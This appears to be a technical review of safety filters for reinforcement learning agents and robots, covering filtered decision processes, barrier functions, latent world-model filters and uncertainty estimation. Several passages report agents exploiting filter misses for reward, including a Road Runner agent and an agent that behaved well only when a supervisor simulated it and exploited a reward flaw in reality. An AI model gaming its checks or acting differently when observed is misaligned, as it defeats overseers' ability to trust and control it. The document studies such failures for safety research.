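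This matters most in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try out actions. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by never taking a minimum over all actions. A second network, V(s), learns a single hazard value for each state from logged actions alone. Its training loss penalizes V more for being above a logged action's hazard than for being below it. V therefore settles near the hazard of the safer logged actions, and the recursion uses V in place of the minimum.

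The FOCAL method also keeps the policy close to the data. The policy learns to reproduce logged actions, but training favors higher-reward actions in states that look safe and less hazardous actions in states that don't. At run time, FOCAL samples candidate actions and filters them with the critics. As estimated danger rises, it samples more narrowly so that the candidates stay more typical of the data. In the November 2026 paper, FOCAL stayed within the cost limits on every task tested from a standard offline benchmark and matched or exceeded the reward of other methods. These limits allow some violations, so failures may still have occurred.

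### When every action looks dangerous

All these remedies depend on detecting what is unfamiliar, and they are worse at detecting new states than new actions. The conservative term compares logged actions with the policy's actions only in states from the log, so it does not directly raise the risk estimates in states the agent has never visited. FOCAL becomes cautious when V(s) indicates danger, but in a new state V(s) is itself a guess. An ensemble adds a margin in a new state only if its members disagree there. Other filters learn their safety values inside a world model and can check whether a state is unfamiliar to that model.

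A designer could instead raise every risk estimate, which doesn't require knowing what is familiar to the critic. But Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that if the critic overestimates risk too much, no action passes, and an agent that keeps sampling until it finds a permitted one never moves again. Srinivasan and colleagues had a similar problem early on, when their critic rejected most safe actions and kept the agent from earning reward, so they had to leave the filter out when computing the critic's training targets.

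When the critic permits no actions, both methods run the action with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold then no longer protects against an action whose risk was underestimated. Making the critic uniformly more pessimistic doesn't change the choice, because every estimate rises by the same amount. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor when a recovery policy is hard to learn. That would help in tasks where the critic usually detected the danger in time, but not on their physical robot, where it raised no alarm before any of the violations.

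## Policies trained with the filter in place

If a filter runs throughout training, the policy may learn to avoid actions that the filter would override, or it may learn which dangerous actions get through. Engineers have also worried about performance, because a policy that ignores the filter can keep proposing blocked actions, and the robot then jerks back and forth between the policy's actions and the filter's corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained with a perfect filter can do as well in the long run as the best safe policy.

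### The filtered decision process

Their model has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities, reward r and discount γ, plus a set of failure states. It allows only policies that avoid failure with probability 1. Many other methods for safe learning limit the expected cost of violations instead, which permits occasional failures.

Let Ω be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in Ω. A perfect filter φ receives the policy's proposal a in state s and returns an action φ(s, a) that meets two conditions:

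- The returned action is always safe.
- If the proposal was already safe, the filter returns it unchanged.

The first condition rules out misses and the second rules out false alarms.

Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. The policy proposes a, the environment carries out φ(s, a), and the policy gets the reward for that action. This *filtered process* is an ordinary decision process, so a standard algorithm can learn in it without knowing that a filter exists. If the filter is perfect and never changes, and every episode starts in Ω, three things follow:

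1. The agent never leaves Ω, even during training.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy is within ε of the best return in the filtered process, running it through the same filter gives a safe policy within ε of the best safe return.

The third result comes from comparing two equations. The best value in the filtered process satisfies

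V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). The best value for a safe policy satisfies

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

The first condition means that φ returns only safe actions, and the second means that it can return any safe action, because the policy only has to propose it. Both maxima therefore cover the same set of actions, so the equations are identical. Since γ is below 1, they have only one bounded solution, and the two best values are equal.

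This step requires a perfect filter. A false alarm can remove a safe action from the first maximum, which may make the best filtered return too low, while a miss adds a dangerous action, which may make it too high.

### A miss that pays and a miss that doesn't

Suppose a delivery robot must get past a school playground it is forbidden to enter. The filter detects the danger at the north gate but not at the south gate.

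| Proposal | Filter's response | Reward if the shortcut is fast | Reward if the shortcut is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go around | Allows it | 5 | 5 |
| North gate | Sends the robot around | 5 | 5 |
| South gate | Allows it | 8 | 2 |

The best safe reward is 5 in both cases. If the shortcut is fast, the best policy in the filtered process earns 8 by crossing the playground on every delivery. If the shortcut is slow, the best policy never uses the south gate, but the filter's miss can still do harm during training. A robot that picks a random proposal 3% of the time would enter the playground about 100 times in 10,000 deliveries.

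A filter miss that increases reward can become common even if it starts out very rare. If each training update raises the odds of choosing the south gate by 10%, the odds go from one in a million to even in 145 updates. But the robot first has to try the gate by chance, which could take a long time.

The Road Runner agent was in the first situation, because a death that the blocker missed let it replay a level and score more. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the blocker wasn't perfect. But finding the best policy in the filtered process, as the theorem predicts training will do, is harmful when that policy exploits a miss, and a better learning algorithm would only find it more reliably.

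If a filter misses some unsafe actions but never blocks a safe one, every safe policy is still available, so the best return with the filter in place is at least as high as the best safe return. It is higher only if a policy can beat every safe policy by taking unsafe actions that the filter misses. A return above the best safe return is therefore a warning sign, although designers rarely know the best safe return.

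In one experiment in *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a simulated object had to stay within a distance of 1 from the center, but its reward was highest at a distance of 2. The filter was a network that learned to change the policy's proposed actions as little as possible, with a penalty for actions that a safety critic rated as dangerous. With the full penalty, the object stayed safe in every run where that was possible. Its average return was −220.6, just below the optimal safe controller's −219.4.

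Cutting the filter's penalty to a quarter left only 0.01% of those runs safe and raised the return to −208.2, better than the optimal safe controller's. In a car task, the same cut left 95.3% of runs safe and barely changed the return, from 19.2 to 19.0. Weakening the filter probably created many misses at once, so the policy didn't have to search for one rare gap. Still, safety collapsed only in the task where violations raised the return.

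### Training a car behind two filters

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated car with two tasks. In one it had to reach a goal without hitting any of four pillars, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle. In both, it had to stay inside a square wall. They compared two filters that shared a learned fallback policy:

- The value filter allowed a proposal if a learned safety estimate was high enough.
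- The rollout filter simulated the proposal followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed it only if the car could come safely to a stop.

A stopped car stays safe in these tasks, so the rollout filter has no misses if its simulation is accurate. It may still have false alarms, since the fallback may fail to stop the car when a better fallback could.

Each method had five training runs per task, with 100,000 steps per run on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The rollout filter allowed no violations in its 1.25 million steps. The value filter allowed some, but fewer than either an ordinary agent whose episodes ended at a violation or constrained policy optimization (CPO), which trains within a budget for violations.

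Both filtered policies scored at least as well as the ordinary agent. On the circle task, the rollout filter led to a significantly higher return, perhaps because it kept the car from wasting time crashing into the wall.

The value filter's results show that a filter that misses some violations can work well when the policy can't increase its return by exploiting them. Here a violation ended the episode, so the car lost all later reward. Oh and colleagues had tried several thresholds for this filter and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations, so its results look somewhat better than those of a first attempt would.

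### What the policy learns from an override

The theorem covers where training ends up, but not how long it takes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes *action aliasing*, in which a filter that picks the nearest safe action may turn many different unsafe proposals into the same action. Those proposals all earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn from it which ones were close to being acceptable.

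Designers often respond by penalizing the policy for being corrected, and *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reviews several versions of this penalty. In the playground example, the penalty would discourage the robot from proposing the north gate. But the filter never corrects the robot for proposing the south gate, so the penalty doesn't reduce the reward the robot gains when the filter misses the danger there.

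Another choice is whether the training data record the action the policy proposed or the one the robot carried out. In the filtered process, the data contain the proposed action, so the policy learns how the filter responds. Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that if the data contain the executed action instead, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, converges to the best policy for a world with no filter. This policy has no incentive to work around the filter, but it may keep proposing actions the filter blocks.

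They also tested several algorithms in a small world where the agent could do a task either in simulation or in reality. In reality, completing the task gave a reward of 2, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function gave 3. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real episode and the agent received −3.

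Under Q-learning, the agent kept attempting to exploit the flaw and being caught. An evolutionary algorithm, which compares only the total rewards of whole policies, found a policy that completed the task in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Both results occurred in all 100 training runs.

The choice of algorithm and data can therefore remove the incentive to fool a filter. It doesn't make a filter's miss safe when that miss leads to more reward, because the robot still earns 8 when it actually goes through the south gate.

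### Two robots and a touchdown game

*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to a game between two four-legged robots. They start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 meter field, and the first to reach the other end wins. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If they collide, the robot that was approaching faster is at fault.

In this game, an action is safe only if it keeps the robot in its safe set whatever the opponent does. A perfect filter must return only safe actions and leave safe proposed actions unchanged.

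A policy's *exploitability* is how far its result against its most damaging opponent falls short of the result that perfect play could guarantee. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. According to the theorem, if two policies form an equilibrium of the filtered game, then those policies, run through the same filters, also form an equilibrium of the original game when both players must play safely. A safe opponent then cannot exploit either filtered policy.

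The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could gain by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter would leave that policy's actions unchanged, so the same switch would gain the player just as much in the filtered game. The original pair would then not have been an equilibrium.

This argument fails if the filter has false alarms, because the filter might block the winning switch. If the filter misses some dangerous actions, an equilibrium of the filtered game may rely on one of them, so the resulting policies may not be safe. Even with perfect filters, the theorem does not guarantee safety against an opponent that plays recklessly.

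The Safety to Competence (S2C) method first trains a fallback policy to stay safe, an adversary to make it fail, and a critic to estimate the danger. These become the filter. Two policies then learn to play the game with the filter in place, sometimes against older versions of themselves, and each robot keeps its filter at deployment.

For comparison, the researchers trained policies with four other methods for safe learning. They tested each policy without a filter and with S2C's filter added afterwards, giving eight baselines. They ran each method through 31,200 simulated games.

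| Training method | Wins, no filter | Safe games, no filter | Wins, with filter | Safe games, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | not tested | not tested | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| End the episode at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Penalize violations | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Violation budget with an adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

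Adding the filter after training made every baseline safer but did little to help it win. In a second version of the game, with one robot attacking and the other defending, the filter often reduced wins. The policy whose training episodes ended at a violation won 68.1% of these games without the filter and 46.0% with it. The researchers attribute this to the filter repeatedly interrupting the baselines, which kept proposing unsafe actions.

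Zhang and colleagues found a similar loss of return in their car task. A policy trained without the filter had a return of 9.0 when run with it, compared with 19.2 for a policy trained with it. These results are good evidence that a policy can learn to work with a filter, but only if it trains with the filter in place.

The evidence on exploitability is weaker. The strongest opponent among the nine methods won 11 percentage points more games against S2C than it lost, compared with 54 to 75 points against the baselines. But this opponent came from a fixed pool, and the researchers didn't train a new one to beat the finished S2C policy, so the true exploitability could be higher. S2C also broke a safety rule in 10% of games despite its filter.

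The incentives in this game are nearly the reverse of those in Road Runner. A robot that breaks a safety rule loses, so training discourages it from exploiting the filter's misses. Its opponent wins whenever it can force the robot to break a rule, so practice against strong opponents may teach the robot to avoid situations where its filter is unreliable.

### Playing against a person

The researchers also tested the attack and defense game on a real robot against a human, with ten rounds in each role. As the attacker, S2C scored a touchdown in seven rounds and broke a safety rule in two. As the defender, it held the line in seven rounds and broke a safety rule in one. The strongest baseline overall succeeded in five rounds as the attacker, with four violations, and in six as the defender, with two violations.

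Ten rounds are too few to show that a policy with seven successes is better than one with five. But the test was probably harder for S2C, because the human reached higher average peak speeds against it than against any baseline. None of the baselines had a filter in these trials, so the results don't separate the benefit of the filter from the benefit of training with it in place. Ten rounds also gave the human little chance to find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

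### What a simulated adversary can miss

Training a filter against an adversary can remove many misses before a policy can find them. The touchdown robots used a type of filter from Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, who tested it on a simulated four-legged robot. A learned adversary disturbed the robot in whatever way seemed most likely to make it fail. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with this filter, in 38% with a filter that intervened only at the last moment, and in 16% with no filter. With no failures in 50 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 6%.

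A perfect filter could intervene only at the last moment, but a learned one can't do this reliably because its estimate of the safety margin may be wrong. The more successful filter limits how fast the estimated margin can shrink. This is meant to reduce the number of unsafe proposals it misses, but it also changes some that were already safe.

Adversarial training can also help with real disturbances. *Gameplay Filters* (2024) describes a filter that repeatedly simulates matches between its safety strategy and a virtual adversary, and blocks actions that would lead to failure. It worked on two kinds of physical four-legged robots, even when people tugged at them or they walked on terrain that wasn't in the simulation.

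Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the object that earned more reward outside its safe region tests more directly whether training will find a filter's misses. They froze their finished filter and trained a new policy with it in place. The object still stayed safe in 99.98% of runs. This is encouraging, but the object had only a position and a velocity, so the filter's training could cover nearly every situation. The touchdown robots, by contrast, had 62 observations and 12 joints to control.

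With that many possibilities, a simulated adversary may miss some attacks. The touchdown filter's training method aims for a point where neither the fallback nor the adversary can improve with a small change, but a very different attack might still succeed. The policy that later trains behind the filter also has a different goal, so a robot sprinting for the touchdown line may reach states that the fallback and the adversary never visited.

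The researchers could retrain the filter on the misses the policy finds, but that would change the policy's environment during training, and the convergence theorem assumes a fixed environment. Freezing the filter satisfies that assumption, but any miss that increases the policy's reward then goes uncorrected throughout training.

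## Filters that treat unfamiliar states as unsafe

A filter can't be reliable in situations that neither its data nor its simulated adversaries covered, but it may be able to detect them. Several groups have built filters that treat unfamiliar states as failures, so the robot avoids them just as it avoids walls. The robot loses some freedom as a result, because many unfamiliar states are harmless.

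### Safety values learned inside a world model

Many of these filters use a world model. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced *latent safety filters* to prevent failures that are easy to recognize but hard to describe with a formula, such as spilling candy from an open bag. The filter has three learned parts:

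- A world model compresses camera images into a latent state z, which is a list of numbers, and predicts the next latent state z′ for any action.
- A failure classifier ℓ(z), trained on labeled images, is positive if the state looks safe and negative if a failure has happened.
- A value function V(z) estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure.

The value function should satisfy the *safety Bellman equation*:

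V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }.

V(z) is the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on if it always takes the safest action. Suppose nothing has fallen yet and the current safety margin, ℓ(z), is 2, but even the best action leads to a state with a value of −1. Then V(z) is −1, which means the robot can no longer avoid failure. The safety critics described earlier mostly estimate the risk under the agent's usual policy, whereas V assumes the best possible behavior. The robot learns V by reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions, so this stage causes no real accidents.

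At run time, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state's value, V, is below a small margin, the filter instead sends a fallback action chosen to keep V as high as possible.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In a recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks started to tip, but the classifier didn't detect the failure until step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 starts, the filter reduced failures from 18 to 10 and increased successful lifts from 32 to 40. An SQRL-style safety critic in the same world model had 14 failures at one threshold and 11 at a stricter one, but at the stricter threshold it left 35 lifts unfinished.

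The method also worked on a real robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles. One policy had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end, and the filter reduced its spills from 11 to 4 in 15 runs. Nakamura and colleagues caution that even a perfectly computed V would protect the robot only from failures that its training data allow it to represent.

### A car that jumps to safety

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a world model can make false predictions where its training data have a gap. In their example, a toy car that moves at a constant speed and can only steer has to avoid a gray circle and a purple rectangle. The training data never show the car inside the rectangle. When the model predicts what happens if the car drives into it, the predicted car jumps to a safe place elsewhere on the map.

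The value function treats this jump as an escape. The maximum in the Bellman equation makes the problem worse because it selects the action with the best predicted outcome, and an imaginary escape may have a higher predicted value than any real one. This is the same selection problem as before, except that the optimizer is part of the filter.

A gap in the data can also cause false alarms. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data from a car that only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter labeled states unsafe when the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

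The jump is hard to detect from the predicted state alone, because the car ends up somewhere ordinary. The step that took it there is unfamiliar, so the filter has to measure uncertainty for the state and action together.

Seo and colleagues tested this on a version of the car task whose training data contained no failures. They tried density models, which estimate how common something is in the data. A filter that used the density of states alone missed 44% of unsafe states, and one that used the density of states and actions together missed 12%. Their method, UNISafe, missed 5%.

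### Measuring ignorance without counting noise

UNISafe trains an ensemble of small networks alongside the world model, ten for the car and five for the robot arms. Each network takes a state and an action and predicts the next latent state as a bell curve. The spread of each curve represents randomness in the world, and UNISafe uses the disagreement between the curves to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

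The measure of disagreement is the *Jensen-Rényi divergence*:

u = H(mixture of all the curves) − average H of the individual curves.

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. UNISafe uses the version H = −log ∫ p(z)² dz, which is quick to compute because it has an exact formula for mixtures of bell curves.

For two networks that predict a single number, with the same spread σ and with means a distance d apart, the formula becomes

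u = −ln[ (1 + e^(−d²/4σ²)) / 2 ].

If the means are the same, u is 0, however noisy the outcome. If they are 2 apart and σ is 1, u is 0.38. With the same gap and a σ of 5, u is 0.02, because the gap is small relative to the noise both networks predict. A measure based only on the distance between the means would give the same result for both values of σ.

### Setting the threshold

UNISafe counts a step as unfamiliar if u is above a threshold ε, which Seo and colleagues set by conformal prediction. They treat each whole run as one item because the steps within a run depend on one another and so aren't exchangeable.

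For a block-stacking task, they held out 100 runs and found, for each run, the level that 95% of its uncertainty values stayed below. They set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 levels. For a new run of the same kind, there is at least a 95% chance that uncertainty exceeds ε on no more than 5% of steps.

Like any threshold calibrated only on normal data, this one limits false alarms but not misses. The guarantee also doesn't cover the whole filter, because V is only an approximation.

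In the car task without recorded failures, the researchers tested how much the threshold mattered by moving it 0.3 in each direction:

| Threshold | Unsafe states missed | False alarms on safe states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 3.3% | 14.8% |
| Calibrated | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| 0.3 higher | 56.1% | 1.3% |

For comparison, u can reach about 2.3 with ten networks that predict equal noise. Setting the threshold somewhat too low doubled the false alarms, but setting it too high by the same amount made the filter miss more than half of the unsafe states.

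### Turning away before the boundary

UNISafe then adds unfamiliar steps to the failure set by replacing the margin ℓ(z) in the Bellman equation with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. This margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the step that led to the state was too uncertain. A false escape from the purple rectangle no longer looks safe if the networks disagree about the steps that produce it.

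V is now also negative in states from which the robot can't avoid entering unfamiliar states. The fallback therefore learns to turn away in advance, as it does before a block tips over. A filter that checked only the next step might detect the danger only when the car was already too close to turn away.

To test this, Seo and colleagues trained the plain latent filter and UNISafe on a car's 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones. The plain filter missed 30% of unsafe states, and UNISafe missed 5%. From 181 difficult starts, with the car pointed toward the obstacle, the plain filter's fallback kept the car safe 63% of the time, and UNISafe's did so 82% of the time. Over all starts, most of them easy, the plain filter's fallback kept it safe 98% of the time and UNISafe's 97%. With 500 random drives in the data, the two filters were equally accurate, so measuring uncertainty helped mainly where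 data were scarce.

The car task also shows that unfamiliar states can be safe. The car could avoid the obstacle by driving off the edge of the map, where the world model had no data, so the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the filter's uncertainty penalty there. A real robot would rarely have such information.

### Pulling a block out of a stack

The largest test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The researchers ran the main task policy, trained with reinforcement learning, from 1,000 random starts. They also tested a diffusion policy, a generative policy trained to imitate 200 safe runs.

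| Task policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Diffusion | None | 52% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| Diffusion | Plain latent filter | 42% | 51% | 7% | 9% |
| Diffusion | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% | 38% |

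With the reinforcement learning policy, UNISafe prevented about half of the failures and turned most of those runs into successes. With the diffusion policy, it prevented about two-thirds, but the robot ran out of time in most of those runs. In both cases, it overrode the policy on more than a third of all steps.

The diffusion policy failed more often with the plain filter than with no filter. The filter also raised its failure rate from 58% to 62% in a harder version of the task with varied blocks. Seo and colleagues found that the plain filter overestimates the safety of unfamiliar actions, so its fallback can propose dangerous ones. The training data may also have contributed, because the world model learned from runs of the reinforcement learning policy, and the diffusion policy probably took the model into less familiar situations.

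How the filter measured uncertainty affected how much it blocked. A version of UNISafe that didn't separate uncertainty caused by noise from uncertainty caused by lack of data failed slightly less often with the reinforcement learning policy, in 18% of runs, but it overrode 51% of steps and left 28% of runs unfinished. Two filters that relied on a conservative training loss, as conservative critics do, failed in 33% and 41% of runs.

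To test whether the task policy could learn to avoid uncertainty by itself, the researchers trained another policy on recorded data and subtracted a penalty for ensemble disagreement from its reward. It failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe reduced this to 26%, but left 33% of runs unfinished. A penalty lets the policy accept uncertainty when the reward is high enough, whereas the filter is meant to rule out any step whose uncertainty is above the threshold.

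None of these task policies trained with the filter in place, so they could not learn which dangerous actions it missed. The fallback did put some optimization pressure on the ensemble, because it trained to find actions that both the model and the ensemble rated as safe. But it was trained to be safe and gained no reward when the filter missed a dangerous action.

### Jenga with a real robot

The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that had to remove a block from a Jenga tower. They trained the world model on 720 runs, 90 of which ended in failure, and replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the plain latent filter, even though the researchers had raised the plain filter's safety margin to make it more cautious.

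A replayed sequence can't respond to the filter, so this is an even milder test than one with a fixed policy. The replays included no safe sequences, so they don't measure false alarms. In a separate demonstration, a person controlled the arm and could still tilt and pull blocks freely when the movements were safe.

If even the fallback's next step is too uncertain, UNISafe stops the robot so a person can take over. In the Jenga task, the system kept working when the target block's color changed but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training data.

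### Barrier functions that keep a robot near its data

Another way to look ahead is to use a *barrier function*. As Kang (2022) explains in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, this function accounts for future steps in advance, so the robot can stay safe at run time by checking one step at a time.

A *control barrier function* B(x) is at least 0 in a chosen safe set of states and negative outside it. In every safe state, some action must also keep B from falling too fast. In a simple version the condition is

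rate of change of B ≥ −k · B(x),

where k is a positive constant. If k is 2 per second, B may fall by at most 2 per second when it is 1, by 0.2 per second when it is 0.1, and not at all when it reaches 0. The robot therefore never leaves the safe set if B and the model of its motion are exact. The touchdown robots used a filter of this type, which changes the policy's action as little as the condition allows.

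Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, trained a barrier function B from recordings of safe behavior alone, so their method has to create its own examples of unsafe states. It first trains a network to estimate how likely each action is in the recordings. It then samples random actions, keeps the unlikely ones, and uses a learned model to predict the state each leads to. Training pushes B below 0 in these states and above 0 in the recorded ones.

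They tested the filter with simple controllers in two simulated tasks, using camera images. A robot heading straight for its goal spent 46.7% of its time in collision or outside the room, and the filter reduced this to 0.3%. A car driving straight ahead in a corridor with four corners spent 81% of its time in contact with a wall, and the filter reduced this to 1.6%.

An ensemble filter that looked only one step ahead barely helped. It searched 200 random actions for one with low disagreement, and allowed the originally proposed action if it found none. The robot still spent about 43% of its time in collision or outside the room, and the car spent about 80% against a wall. This supports looking further ahead, although the filter may also have done worse because it allowed the proposed action when its search failed.

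*Lyapunov Density Models* (2022), the paper behind Kang's post, applies the same idea directly to the density of the data. Its function G satisfies

G(s, a) = max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) },

where P(s, a) is the density of the training data at a state and action. This is the safety Bellman equation with the signs reversed and data density in place of the safety margin. G records how far into sparse data the robot will have to go, even if it always chooses the best action. The filter blocks actions for which G is above a limit.

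Kang shows that a simulated one-legged hopper falls over if that limit is too loose and stands still if it is too strict. Kang also warns that the learned function can be wrong in unfamiliar states, which makes it less effective at keeping the robot out of them.

### When the filter changes the data

Tabbara and Sibai (2025) point out in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* that a filter also causes some drift itself, because it changes the robot's actions and the robot then visits different states from those in the recordings. Engineers could retrain the filter on new runs collected with it, but those runs may be unsafe while the filter is still learning.

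The *conservative control barrier function* learns from both safe and unsafe recordings. Training samples random actions in recorded safe states, predicts the states they lead to, and lowers the safety score B in those predicted states, especially where B is highest. Other terms in the training loss keep B positive in the recorded safe states. The conservative critics are trained similarly, except that their training raises a risk estimate instead of lowering a safety score.

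They tested it with several controllers. One had learned to imitate recordings and had to steer around an obstacle using images from above:

| Filter | Reached the goal | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 36% |
| Ordinary learned barrier function | 68% | 6% |
| In-distribution barrier function | 96% | 14% |
| Conservative barrier function | 86% | 0% |

Each result comes from 50 runs, so even the observed collision rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 6%. The conservative filter reduced the number of successes, but by less than the ordinary filter did.

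In a similar task that used positions instead of images, the in-distribution barrier function failed badly. With one controller, every run had a collision and none reached the goal. Tabbara and Sibai attribute this to the recorded paths lying close together, which made the states the method generated as unsafe examples overlap with real safe ones. The method was also sensitive to the threshold for calling an action unlikely. Its developers reported much better results on other tasks and data, so its performance seems to depend heavily on both.

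The conservative filter also did well in a simulated swimming task with a speed limit. The average violation score over five controllers was 0.59 with the conservative filter, 1.49 with no filter, 2.34 with the ordinary learned barrier, and 5.1 with the in-distribution one, where anything below 1 counted as safe. The last two filters made the robot less safe than having no filter, as also happened with the plain latent filter and the diffusion policy.

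Neither kind of learned barrier function guarantees safety, because training enforces the conditions only at sampled states. The task controllers were fixed, as in the UNISafe tests.

### Training the policy and the filter in turns

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, alternate between retraining the filter and freezing it while the policy learns. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats four steps:

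1. Train an ensemble of models on all the data so far to predict how the robot moves.
2. Train a filter inside this learned model. It earns 1 for each step that is both safe and predictable, and a large penalty when the robot fails or enters an uncertain region.
3. Freeze the filter and train a new policy behind it, partly in the model and partly in the real environment.
4. Add the new data and return to step 1.

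The filter divides the possible actions with a flat boundary and allows those on one side. A penalty for blocking too much keeps it from becoming needlessly strict. The policy also receives a penalty proportional to the size of each correction.

As the data grow, the model has low uncertainty in more states, so the next filter can allow more of them. Dyna-SAuR's restrictions on unfamiliar states are therefore meant to be temporary, whereas UNISafe's threshold stays fixed after training.

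In one simulated task, a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a goal far outside the region covered by the initial data, so the reward drew the policy toward the edge of the states the filter treated as familiar. This tests the filter harder than a fixed policy does, because the policy could earn more reward by crossing that edge early. The agent still failed at most once during training, while the comparison methods had at least 100 times as many failures. It also earned more reward than the other safe methods.

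Dyna-SAuR reduced failures by a similar factor for a simulated two-legged walker and earned about as much reward as the best of the other safe methods. A learning method with no safety mechanism earned more reward in both tasks.

These failure counts exclude any failures in the initial data. Dyna-SAuR needed 30,000 recorded steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. The walker's data came from a partly trained policy, with every second action replaced by a random one. A walker controlled this way probably falls often, so some failures may simply have happened during data collection instead of training.

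Retraining helps the filter keep up with the policy. About half of the filter's practice runs use the latest policy with some noise added, so the filter learns about the actions the policy now tends to take. The filter also practices often in states shortly before earlier simulated failures, and leaving this out led to more real failures. Each policy trains for only 40,000 real steps before the next filter replaces the old one, so the policy has less time to exploit a gap in the filter than in Road Runner, where the exploit took 16 million frames to appear.

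However, the filter trains entirely inside the learned model, so more training won't correct the mistake if the model confidently predicts that a dangerous action is safe. Real data might, but only after the policy has tried the action. Neither task rewarded the agent for failing, so the experiments don't show whether retraining would keep up with a policy that gained reward from such errors.

The method also expanded the familiar region less in the walker task, which has 17 state variables, than in the cart task, which has four. The walker's reward soon stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues think the method most needs better exploration in such high-dimensional spaces.

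## When the filter's uncertainty estimate stays low and wrong

UNISafe steers a robot away from steps where its ensemble's predictions disagree, so it adds no protection when those predictions agree but are wrong. For example, in *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives of a toy car, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. There, the car travels farther per step than the model predicts, so it has to start turning earlier to avoid an obstacle.

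The ensemble's disagreement barely changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal also mapped the disagreement across positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone. The example covers a single drive, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

### Why the whole ensemble can be wrong together

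Suppose several networks predict a quantity whose true value is y. Let f be one network's prediction and f̄ the average prediction. Then

average of (f − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (f − f̄)².

The first term on the right is the error the networks share, and the second is their disagreement. A filter can compute the disagreement without knowing y, but not the shared error.

Suppose the car moved 1 unit per step in training. In the slippery zone it moves 1.5, but five networks predict 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. Their average squared error is 0.2502, and disagreement among the networks accounts for only 0.0002 of it.

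The networks agree because they all learned from drives at the same speed, so their predictions about speed could hardly differ. The positions and steering commands in the zone were also ordinary. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same problem in software for risk decisions, where comparing models can't detect a change that affects all of them identically.

Networks can also share an error where they have plenty of data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained ten networks on samples from a curve that oscillates rapidly on one side. Regularization, which discourages fitting noise, made them all smooth over the oscillations. Their predictions agreed, so the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty stayed low, and the shared error appeared in their estimates of random noise instead. This could weaken UNISafe's score further, because the score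 gives less weight to disagreement when the networks predict a lot of noise.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds on the real uncertainty. In their experiments, training each network on a different random sample of the data, as ThriftyDAgger does, still gave estimates that were too low.

### Imagined rollouts that drift back to familiar states

World models can also hide errors that build up over many imagined steps. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model used in Dreamer, a popular reinforcement learning method. They trained models with five random seeds on each of four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. They estimated uncertainty with five-member ensembles.

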